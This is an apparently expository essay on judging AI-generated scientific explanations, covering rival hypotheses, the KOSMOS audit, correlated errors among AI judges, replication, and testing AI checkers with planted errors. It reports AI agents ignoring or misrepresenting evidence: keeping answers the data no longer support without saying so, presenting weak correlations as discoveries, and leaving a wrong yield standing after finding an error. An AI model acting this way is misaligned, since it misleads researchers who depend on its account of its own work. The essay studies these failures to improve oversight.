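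How much a result helps decide between rival explanations depends on how probable it is under each. Suppose explanations A and B seem equally likely, and a result has a probability of 90 per cent if A is true and 10 per cent if B is true. If the result occurs, the odds shift by a factor of 90/10, from even to 9 to 1 in favour of A.

If B instead gives the same result a probability of 80 per cent, the factor is only 90/80. The odds become 1.125 to 1, and the chance that A is right rises from 50 to about 53 per cent. It would take 19 independent results like this in a row to reach odds of 9 to 1. If both explanations gave the result the same probability, no number of repetitions would change the odds. A researcher who reports only that A predicted the result with 90 per cent probability has left out B's probability, which readers need to judge how strongly the result favours A.

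These odds also compare only A and B. Suppose that each started with a 10 per cent chance of being right, and that the other 80 per cent belonged to explanations nobody had considered. If the result had an average probability of 50 per cent under those other explanations, A would now have an 18 per cent chance of being right. It would still be nine times as likely as B, but it would probably be wrong. In practice nobody could do this calculation, because nobody knows what an explanation they haven't thought of would predict.

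### Choosing the best explanation available

Scientists often accept whichever explanation accounts for the evidence best, as the astronomers did with Neptune. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that people can only choose from the explanations they have come up with, so they may be choosing "the best of a bad lot". In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven et al., 1997), he and his co-authors point out that the objection would hold even if the best possible explanation were always true, because people would still need a reason to think they had come up with it.

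The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes several ways to repair inference to the best explanation, which can fail when the true explanation is not on the list. Adding "none of the above" guarantees that the list contains the truth, but this entry makes no specific predictions, so nobody can compare it with the others. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton would accept the best explanation only if it were also good enough, but philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers concludes only that the best explanation on the list is closer to the truth than the others on it. This weaker conclusion avoids the problem, and nobody should conclude more than this from an AI system's own ranking of its hypotheses.

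Van Fraassen argues that the right explanation may not be among those considered. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that it usually isn't. When Aristotle's theory of motion was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford finds the same pattern in virtually every field, and infers that today's theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

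Many philosophers are not troubled by possible rival explanations that nobody can describe. Philip Kitcher says he will consider a rival once somebody produces one. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, makes the more specific criticism that individual scientists may overlook an alternative without science as a whole doing so. Stanford's historical cases are a better reason for caution about sweeping theories than about narrow claims. For example, a biologist who asks which of two known proteins blocks a reaction may well be considering the right answer already.

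AI systems can add to the list of possible explanations. Co-Scientist proposed a hypothesis about phage tails that the biologists had overlooked for years. But many variations on familiar ideas would help little if the right explanation needs a concept that neither people nor the system has.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch proposes judging explanations by how hard they are to vary. His best-known example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could change the goddess, her mood or the reason for it and still explain winter. The details of the modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, are much harder to change. The tilt also means the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, which the myth could explain only with an extra story.

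In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) gives three signs of a bad explanation: it seems not to account for the facts, seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or "could easily be adapted to account for anything". Scientists reject most ideas on grounds like these, without an experiment. This matters more when AI systems produce hypotheses faster than anyone can test them.

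Deutsch says an explanation is better the more it is constrained by the facts and by other good explanations. This criterion looks circular, because judging one explanation requires already knowing which others are good, and the same problem arises for each of those.

This problem can be avoided because two of the three marks do not involve other explanations. A person can first ask whether an explanation covers the facts, and whether it could have covered the opposite facts just as easily. They can then use the explanations that pass to judge others, and revisit earlier verdicts when conflicts appear. This is consistent with Deutsch's view that every such verdict is tentative.

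The criterion can therefore be used to compare rivals without vicious circularity, but it falls far short of certifying that an explanation is true. Two careful people who start with different background theories can reach different verdicts. The mark about conflict also counts against new ideas, at least at first, since a radical theory usually conflicts with one that people have good reason to accept. Deutsch also says that a good explanation can be less true than a bad one. Neptune and Vulcan were similar explanations based on the same fixed theory, and only observation showed that Neptune was real and Vulcan was not.

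Deutsch would also reject the calculation with odds, because he thinks evidence never makes a theory more probable. In his account, a *crucial test* needs at least two good explanations of the same facts, and ideally every possible result would count against all but one of them. Without a good rival, an experiment can only show that a theory has a problem. When neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, physicists kept relativity, and the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable. On either view of probability, the practical advice is to look for a result that the rival explanations predict differently.

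People can partly test an AI's explanation without knowing the right answer by giving the system the opposite result and asking it to explain that. If the second explanation is as convincing as the first, the first did little to account for what happened.

### The KOSMOS audit

Chance may also explain a result that already has a convincing explanation. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) examined three radiation biology hypotheses from KOSMOS, an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses on its own. For each hypothesis, they rebuilt the analysis and compared the genes KOSMOS chose with thousands of random choices from the same data.

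The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40). Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6 per cent had a correlation at least as strong.

Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis refuted, which is too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in 12 if every ranking were equally likely. The data could hardly have supported the hypothesis even if it were true. The audit does show that KOSMOS had no good evidence when it presented the link as a discovery.

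The second hypothesis named two genes whose activity before radiation was supposed to predict how breast cancer cells would respond. In 16 cell lines, the gene OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the response, and 34.1 per cent of random genes did at least as well. The other half of the hypothesis, about the gene CDO1, was the audit's only success. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39 per cent of random genes matched.

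The third was a set of 12 genes for predicting which prostate cancer patients would relapse after treatment. In 248 patients, a score based on these genes put about 61 per cent of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, against 50 per cent for guessing. Fewer than 2 per cent of random gene sets did as well. But 37 per cent of random sets had at least as large an estimated effect on the risk of relapse, so Nusrat and Nusrat classified the result as uncertain. They suspect that the 12-gene set, like many random ones, mostly tracks how fast cells multiply.

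Even the success is provisional, because the audit used the same data that KOSMOS had analysed. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1, so a system could have found such a gene by searching the data for strong correlations, without insight into biology. KOSMOS had also proposed that CDO1 helps control the response. The audit supports the claim that CDO1 is correlated with the response, but testing that explanation would require changing the gene's activity and seeing whether the response changes.

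### How AI scientists use evidence

An AI system's record of its work might show whether it had good reasons for a hypothesis. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required agents to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, an agent had to use a limited amount of liquid to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated sample by adding chemicals, running flame tests and watching for colour changes.

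The agents did well on the procedural tasks when they had enough guidance, but even the best scored below 60 per cent on the hardest versions of the chemical identification tasks. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the agents' written records, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief. On 25 records that people also labelled, Claude's labels matched theirs 95.7 per cent of the time.

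In 68 per cent of the records, an agent gathered evidence and then did not use it. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Agents changed their minds because of contrary evidence in only 26 per cent, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7 per cent. Giving an agent the first steps of an earlier successful attempt helped with procedural tasks, but on the harder tasks it improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

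Ignoring a result is not always a mistake. Agents ignored results most often on the procedural tasks (82 per cent of records), where many results require no change of plan. The 60 per cent rate on hypothesis-driven tasks is more worrying, because there the evidence was supposed to decide the answer. The study used fairly old models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B), so its percentages may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

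Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents reach a result cannot justify it. A later experiment could still confirm the result, just as it could confirm a human guess. The agents' poor reasoning matters most where people cannot run that experiment and must rely on the system's account of its evidence.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, October 2026) tested newer models by editing the data and checking whether their answers changed. This method does not depend on what the models write about their reasoning. The study used 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, with several versions of each dataset. One version shuffled the cells and genes without affecting the correct answer. Another removed the evidence for that answer, and a third reversed the evidence so that the data supported a different option. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed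 that each edit had the intended effect. The method is related to metamorphic testing, but it changes a dataset instead of a program's input.

Agents running three Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, they gave that answer in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original one in 30 per cent. Zhang and Li counted a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and followed it when it was reversed. By that standard, the score fell from 95 to 41 per cent.

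In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, after the researchers deleted that gene from the data. It noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway because it was the only option left. The benchmark marked the answer correct.

A biologist might also reject data that contradicted well-established facts, but would normally mention the conflict. In most of the runs that kept the original answer, the output did not mention it. To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs whose answers matched the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent.

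This is encouraging for new questions, where a model has no answer to recall, because the agents could analyse the evidence when they had to. But on four synthetic genetics problems where recall could help little, the best Claude model scored only 42 per cent and the other two scored 17 and 0. Faulty analysis may therefore be a bigger problem than recall on new questions.

Reading the analysis was a poor way to catch these failures. Zhang and Li gave other AI models the benchmark's original answer and asked them to grade the runs. When the evidence had been reversed, the graders usually scored a run that ignored the change higher than one that followed it. They did considerably better when asked to grade the use of evidence instead. The study covers only 22 questions, most with a fixed set of options, but a researcher can use the same idea without an answer key by removing the data an AI's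 explanation is supposed to rest on. If the AI still offers the same explanation, those data were not the reason for it.

### Accurate models and faithful accounts

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if an AI predicted accurately, used the data, and came with a correct account of how the AI worked, this would not justify a claim about how nature works.

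Some models learn to predict something, such as a diagnosis, and some methods report which features of the input a model relied on. A model is *reliable* if its predictions match what happens. An account of a model is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model computes. Researchers check reliability and faithfulness without comparing the model's inner workings with those of nature.

Oh and Jin develop their argument through three cases, the first of which is real. Researchers trained models to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The models did well on images held back from training but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. They had relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray, which happened to indicate the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. An account of the model accurately described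 this reliance, but readers needed outside knowledge to see that a marker is not a sign of disease.

The second case is harder to catch. Suppose that in every hospital researchers can test, sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones during the X-ray. A model that detects posture and one that detects disease then make the same predictions everywhere, so no patient changes the odds in the earlier calculation. To tell the models apart, researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and no such patient turns up naturally.

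Researchers have to create or find a case where the rival explanations predict different results. They could add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward where staff position everyone in the same way. Either approach requires knowledge of disease or hospitals that they cannot get from the model's accuracy or a description of how it works.

In the third case, the model has no such flaw and predicts perfectly for every possible input. Oh and Jin point out that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs through different internal steps. One perfect model might therefore work as nature does while another does not, and a faithful account of either would pass the same checks. A scientist who happened to have the first model would hold a true belief only by luck.

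Researchers could respond by building known causes into the model from the start. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful account of such a model could describe nature correctly, but the researchers would have supplied that part of the explanation themselves. The model could still work differently from nature below the level of detail the researchers had fixed.

The argument is sound, and its conclusion is narrow. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful account of a model can suggest a hypothesis about nature worth testing, if theory or other evidence gives it some support. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) likewise defends such accounts as scientific tools when researchers back them with rigorous empirical validation. Neither accuracy nor faithfulness can replace that validation, and Oh and Jin leave open what good validation requires.

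The same limit applies when a language model proposes a mechanism in words. Even a completely honest account of how the model arrived at the idea would describe the model rather than the natural world.

### Designed proteins

Some discoveries are useful even without a correct explanation. Zhang and Li mention teams of AI agents that designed nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies, which researchers then validated in the laboratory. Researchers can test such a design by making the protein, exposing it to its target and measuring how strongly the two bind. The result does not depend on whether the agents had a good reason for choosing the design.

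Measuring whether a designed protein binds to its target is about as close as biology comes to a certificate. The person measuring does not have to know how to design a protein, and a wrong argument for the design will not make a useless protein bind. The measurement can be wrong, but laboratories can repeat it. A protein that binds in a dish may still fail as a medicine.

The stated reason for the design needs a separate test. Suppose an AI says that a protein binds because one particular amino acid fits into a groove on the target. Researchers can replace that amino acid and see whether the binding weakens. Weaker binding could mean that the change removed the contact or that it made the whole protein lose its shape, so they also have to check the altered protein's shape.

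### Where tests are slow, costly or impossible

A binding test can be quick, but testing many other explanations would take years or require deliberately harming patients, which nobody may do. Researchers then look instead for a place where circumstances have already created the comparison they need, such as the ward with fixed positioning. Such a place may not exist, and finding one takes knowledge of the subject.

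Scientists cannot afford to test every idea, even when each experiment is possible on its own. They have always discarded most ideas untested, but AI systems now produce so many that scientists have to do this more often, and with ideas that are fluently argued. Comparisons with random genes, like those in the KOSMOS audit, are a cheap way to remove some of the weakest ideas, but they cannot show which of the remaining ones has the right mechanism.

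Geologists and palaeontologists cannot rerun past events, so they look for traces that one account predicts and another does not. A trace that would have decided between the accounts may no longer exist. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes underdetermination (when the evidence fits more than one account) worse in the historical sciences than in the experimental ones.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that new instruments and background knowledge can separate theories that once seemed to make identical predictions. But some theories may remain impossible to tell apart. The philosopher John Earman points to general relativity, which allows universes with different overall shapes that observers inside them could never distinguish, even if they lived forever. An AI could derive one of these shapes from Einstein's equations without error, and no observation would ever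 show whether it is the shape of the actual universe.

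## Independent checks and replication

Even when an observation could decide between two explanations, whoever makes it can get it wrong. The usual remedy is for someone else to check too, preferably independently.

Two checks are independent if the chance that one misses an error is the same whether or not the other has missed it. If five people each miss 20 per cent of errors and their checks are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03 per cent.

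Now suppose that 10 per cent of errors are invisible to all five people, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same textbook. If each person also misses one in nine of the other errors, they still miss 20 per cent overall. But the chance that all five miss an error is now just over 10 per cent, more than 300 times as high as before. The second checker cuts the share of missed errors from 20 to about 11 per cent, and the third cuts it to 10.1. Adding more checkers who all miss the same errors barely reduces the share further and can't bring it below 10 per cent.

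The five checkers' individual records would be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to know where the errors are and find out which ones the checkers miss together.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers faced this problem with *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and uses the output that most versions give. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Weyuker later suggested a similar comparison for testing programs. Estimates of N-version programming's reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

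*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), directly tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of an older program that had already been through several million tests.

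Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

A shared education doesn't explain the common faults, because they turned up at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

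About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual faults first, leaving mostly the ones people share. If so, an argument that has passed several similar checks may contain few errors, but another check of the same kind is unlikely to find those that remain.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines written mostly by people with little professional experience, and it did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Several programs failed together on only about 0.13 per cent of the tests. The experiment does show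 that nobody can calculate the reliability of an N-version system by multiplying the failure rates of its versions.

It was also possible only because the researchers had a trusted program to compare the others with. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare, because testers would have to wait too long to see enough joint failures. For a new explanation, nobody can count the failures at all, because there is no reference answer.

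Writing many versions of a program used to be very expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that AI has made it cheap enough that people are experimenting with it again. People also commonly ask one AI model to check another's work. Both practices work best when the models make different mistakes.

### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, on questions with three wrong options each, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Among 349 models, on questions that usually had more options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

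Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a user who chose them for variety would have had no warning of this overlap.

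Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also had nine models judge answers without a key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

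A panel of judges helps less with this than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them (5.1 per cent). If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item, on average. In about half of the 51, the models wrongly identified a contradiction.

A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average error correlation would never raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

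It might seem that the answer is to pick models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged the same true and false claims. If two checkers accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

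*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on those claims, the share that both accept is 4 per cent plus 16 per cent times ρ. When ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2 per cent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and improving each checker so that it accepts 15 per cent of false claims reduces the share to 6.8 per cent.

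Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell but the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Reading the internal activity produced fewer shared errors than reading the models' written answers, but only because it was more accurate, since the errors were just as correlated.

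In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. So a person may learn little from two models agreeing, especially on claims that models tend to get wrong. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one of the models must be mistaken.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. In the worst case above, these contradictions proved that at least 11 per cent of the claims both models accepted were false.

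The method can't detect when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. A model that rarely contradicts itself makes mostly errors of this kind, so the method finds the fewest errors in the models people would most want to use as checkers.

Nearly all these figures come from short questions with known answers, and many of the models are now old. They don't show how often two models of late 2026 would miss the same gap in a long proof. Newer models make fewer errors, but the trend Kim and Goel found suggests that models will have a larger share of their errors in common. Kim and colleagues also found that a judge model scores models more accurate than itself too low, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Their test used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so a judge that can follow the reasoning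 might do better. A weaker model that can't follow the reasoning may reject a new explanation because it is new.

Checkers that work in different ways, such as the separately written programs that accepted the Riemann proof, are probably more reliable together than several of the same kind. A language model, a proof assistant and a laboratory test are unlikely to fail for the same reason, though each may test something different.

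### Repeating a study and testing its claim another way

Replication is the standard independent check in the sciences. Researchers can repeat a study with the same procedure and new data, or test its claim by another method.

Repeating a study catches errors that change from one run to the next, such as an unusual sample or a recording error, and makes invented data hard to sustain. It doesn't catch an error built into the procedure, because the repeat will contain it too. In 2011, for example, the team that had reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light ran the experiment again with much shorter pulses, to check whether long pulses had blurred the timing. The neutrinos again seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early, because the faulty cable that caused the error was still in place. The following year ICARUS, a separate detector in the same Italian laboratory, found that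 neutrinos travelled at a speed consistent with that of light.

Testing a claim by another method can expose a faulty procedure. In 2010 a team reported a bacterium that could build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus. The main evidence was that it grew in a medium with arsenic and almost no phosphorus. Other researchers later washed the DNA more thoroughly and found no arsenic bound into it, and they found that the bacterium grew on traces of phosphorus whether or not arsenic was present. Cornelio and colleagues list this among the cases where poor checking wasted years of scientific effort. They also mention reports of new catalysts that chemists could not reproduce because somebody had miscalculated the ingredient amounts. A second laboratory can expose such a mistake if it works out the amounts itself, but it may repeat the mistake if it follows the original recipe.

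If researchers repeat a study with a different method and get a different result, the original claim may be false, or the new method may be measuring something else. If they follow the original procedure closely, there are fewer other explanations for a different result. Researchers therefore often need both types of replication, first to find out whether the effect appears again and then to see whether it still appears with a different method.

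AI-generated claims should be judged against the actual record of human research, in which published findings often fail to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, nearly all of which had reported a statistically significant result. Only 36 per cent of the repeats did so, and the effects were on average about half as large. In SCORE, a much larger project that published its results in 2026, researchers tested claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and about half of the papers replicated. In a related study, several analysts separately reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. About three-quarters of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, so some findings depended on the choice of analysis.

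Laboratory biology has similar problems. One project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers and completed 50 of the experiments. No paper described its experiments in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original scientists for more information. In the repeats, the typical effect was 85 per cent smaller than the original.

A failed replication doesn't prove that a claim is false, since the samples or conditions may have differed in important ways. These rates vary between fields and don't apply to mathematics. But they show that peer review and publication alone are weak evidence that an effect will replicate. Even when it does, rival explanations for it usually remain.

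AI agents can rerun an analysis in minutes. If the reruns use the same data and the same model, agreement between them shows that the result does not depend on chance variation in the model's output, but it can't show that the data were representative or that the model's approach was sound.

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that a careful repeat and an honest report aren't enough for replication at the frontier of science, because researchers may disagree about whether the repeat was competent.

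Collins's main example was a dispute about gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, which were supposed to ring very slightly as a wave passed. Over the next few years, several other groups built detectors and found nothing. Weber replied that their detectors were not as good as his. Collins interviewed the scientists involved and found that they disagreed about which detectors were good and which differences between them mattered.

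Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves of that strength reach the Earth. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depended on whether such waves reach the Earth. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*. It causes no trouble when the right result is already known, as in a school laboratory, where the teacher can tell a pupil who gets a different result to try again.

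The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had other ways to judge a detector. The critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars to imitate a wave, and checked whether the equipment registered them. Their method of analysing the signals picked up these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape, for which his method was better. Some critics then analysed their own data with his method and still found nothing. Weber had also made mistakes that had nothing to do with any theory of gravity. He once reported that his detector and another group's had registered signals at the same moment, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the recordings were actually more than four hours apart.

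Collins answered that testing a detector on artificial pulses assumes the pulses are enough like real gravitational waves. The physicists could not check this directly, because they had no confirmed wave to compare. He is right that calibration needs an assumption, and that someone could reject it without contradicting the readings. But the assumption came from well-tested physics about how metal bars vibrate, so the critics weren't simply assuming their conclusion. The regress is an obstacle when an instrument's output is the only evidence of its quality. When people can also test its parts, feed it known signals and look for ordinary mistakes, they can often escape the regress without being certain of the answer.

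Later researchers used calibration more strictly. In 2010 a few members of LIGO and Virgo, two collaborations that search for gravitational waves with lasers, secretly added a false signal to the detectors. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and wrote a paper before they learned that it was artificial. This showed that the whole procedure, including the people, could find such a signal. LIGO detected a real one in 2015. In 2017 a space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays about two seconds after gravitational waves arrived from two merging neutron stars. A gamma-ray telescope shares very little equipment with a laser detector, so a common fault could hardly explain both results.

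### Testing an AI checker with planted errors

Someone who asks an AI model to check a new explanation may then need to check the model too. If the model finds no mistakes, either the explanation is sound or the model is a poor checker. A person can partly solve this problem by planting errors in work already known to be correct and counting how many the model finds.

Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose somebody plants 20 errors in a long document, and a checker finds 15 of them along with six real ones. The checker found three-quarters of the planted errors, so if it finds real errors at the same rate, the document had about eight real errors and about two remain. Running several checkers on the same document would also show which planted errors they all miss, which their separate scores don't show.

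*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) sets out a procedure of this kind for science. The checker examines a correct report and versions with planted errors, each in a new conversation. The user first makes an ordinary request to evaluate the results, then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what, and finally asks for a line-by-line check. The correct report tests for false objections, since a checker that objected to everything would find every planted error.

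Lavinda tried the procedure on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, using a student experiment that makes adipic acid from cyclohexene. The model immediately found three of the five planted errors: an impossible yield, a wrong melting point and a misread spectrum. It missed the version with far too little hydrogen peroxide for the reaction and the version with 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres, but it found both errors after the remark about the teaching assistant.

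The error with the litres shows how a checker can hide a mistake. The model treated the huge volume as correct, concluded that the peroxide would run out first, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2 per cent. It then commented favourably on the product's purity. When it later identified the wrong unit, it left the yield unchanged, although the correct figure was about 55.5 per cent. A person who saw only that the model had found the error might also have trusted its correction.

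The prompt to look again also led the model to question a correct report. In all six conversations, the model began its second reply by granting that the teaching assistant might be right. In the conversation about the correct report, it kept its correct calculation but raised doubts with little basis, and later called the melting point "almost too good".

This was a small exploratory study. Each version was run once, and one person judged the replies, knowing which errors she had planted. Finding three of five errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Some versions also changed more than one detail. The results are therefore most useful for showing what to measure: how many errors a checker finds, how often it objects to sound work and whether its corrections are right.

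Collins's reply to Franklin also applies to planted errors. They measure how well a checker finds the kinds of error that people think to plant. A wrong unit in a student experiment may be nothing like the error in a new theory, and people are least likely to plant the errors that both they and models overlook. Researchers could plant mistakes that once fooled experts, such as the one in Kempe's proof, but a model may recognise a famous mistake from its training data.

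### Masullo's draft

A checker that can't be relied on to catch every error may still be very useful when it finds one. An example came on 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which covers a large family of related functions.

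According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), a Chinese news report, he began the work as a graduate student at Stanford and spent about 12 years on it. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript closely for months. They had planned for more experts to check it before announcing it, but Vakil released it early because of Alpöge's news.

About eight hours later, Vakil added a note to the post. Torres quotes the note, in which Vakil wrote that several people had told him of problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models". One important calculation seemed to be wrong, and one inference did not follow. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof.

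The AI models found problems in an unfinished draft, not in a proof that experts had approved. Masullo knew that the draft contained many errors and had expected to spend about a year correcting it, and the chapter meant to reach the conclusion was only a placeholder. There is no public count of how many of the models' objections were mistaken, or how many errors they missed. But few people could have found specific problems in 940 pages of new number theory within a working day, and the readers who found them gave Masullo something he could act on.

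Shared errors matter less when models are used to look for problems, because a mathematician can confirm one correct report even if every other model missed the problem. But if no model finds a problem, they may all share a blind spot.

Masullo's draft may be valuable even if it fails, because it takes a different route from Alpöge's proof. The mathematician John Baez thinks that route is worth understanding in any case. 羅 (2026), in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯*, reports that Baez also noticed that some of the AI agents people had set to work on the draft's gaps switched partway through to the proof by Alpöge and Claude. A draft repaired in that way might be correct, but it would no longer be a separate argument for the same claim.

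## How well people judge explanations they cannot test

When an AI model reports a mistake in a proof like Masullo's, a mathematician can check the relevant page. But readers of an explanation often lack the time, equipment or training to test it, so they have to decide from the text alone whether to believe it.

People reading an explanation may respond to its *fluency*, meaning how clear and confident it sounds, or to its *plausibility*, meaning how well it fits what they already believe. They may also find evidence in the text that the claim is true, such as a calculation they can repeat. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluency is a poor sign of truth. Plausibility is a better sign on familiar subjects, where readers' beliefs are mostly correct, but it counts against any idea that conflicts with those beliefs.

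### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. An AI had answered every problem, and half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants saw one of five things alongside each answer, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

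| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

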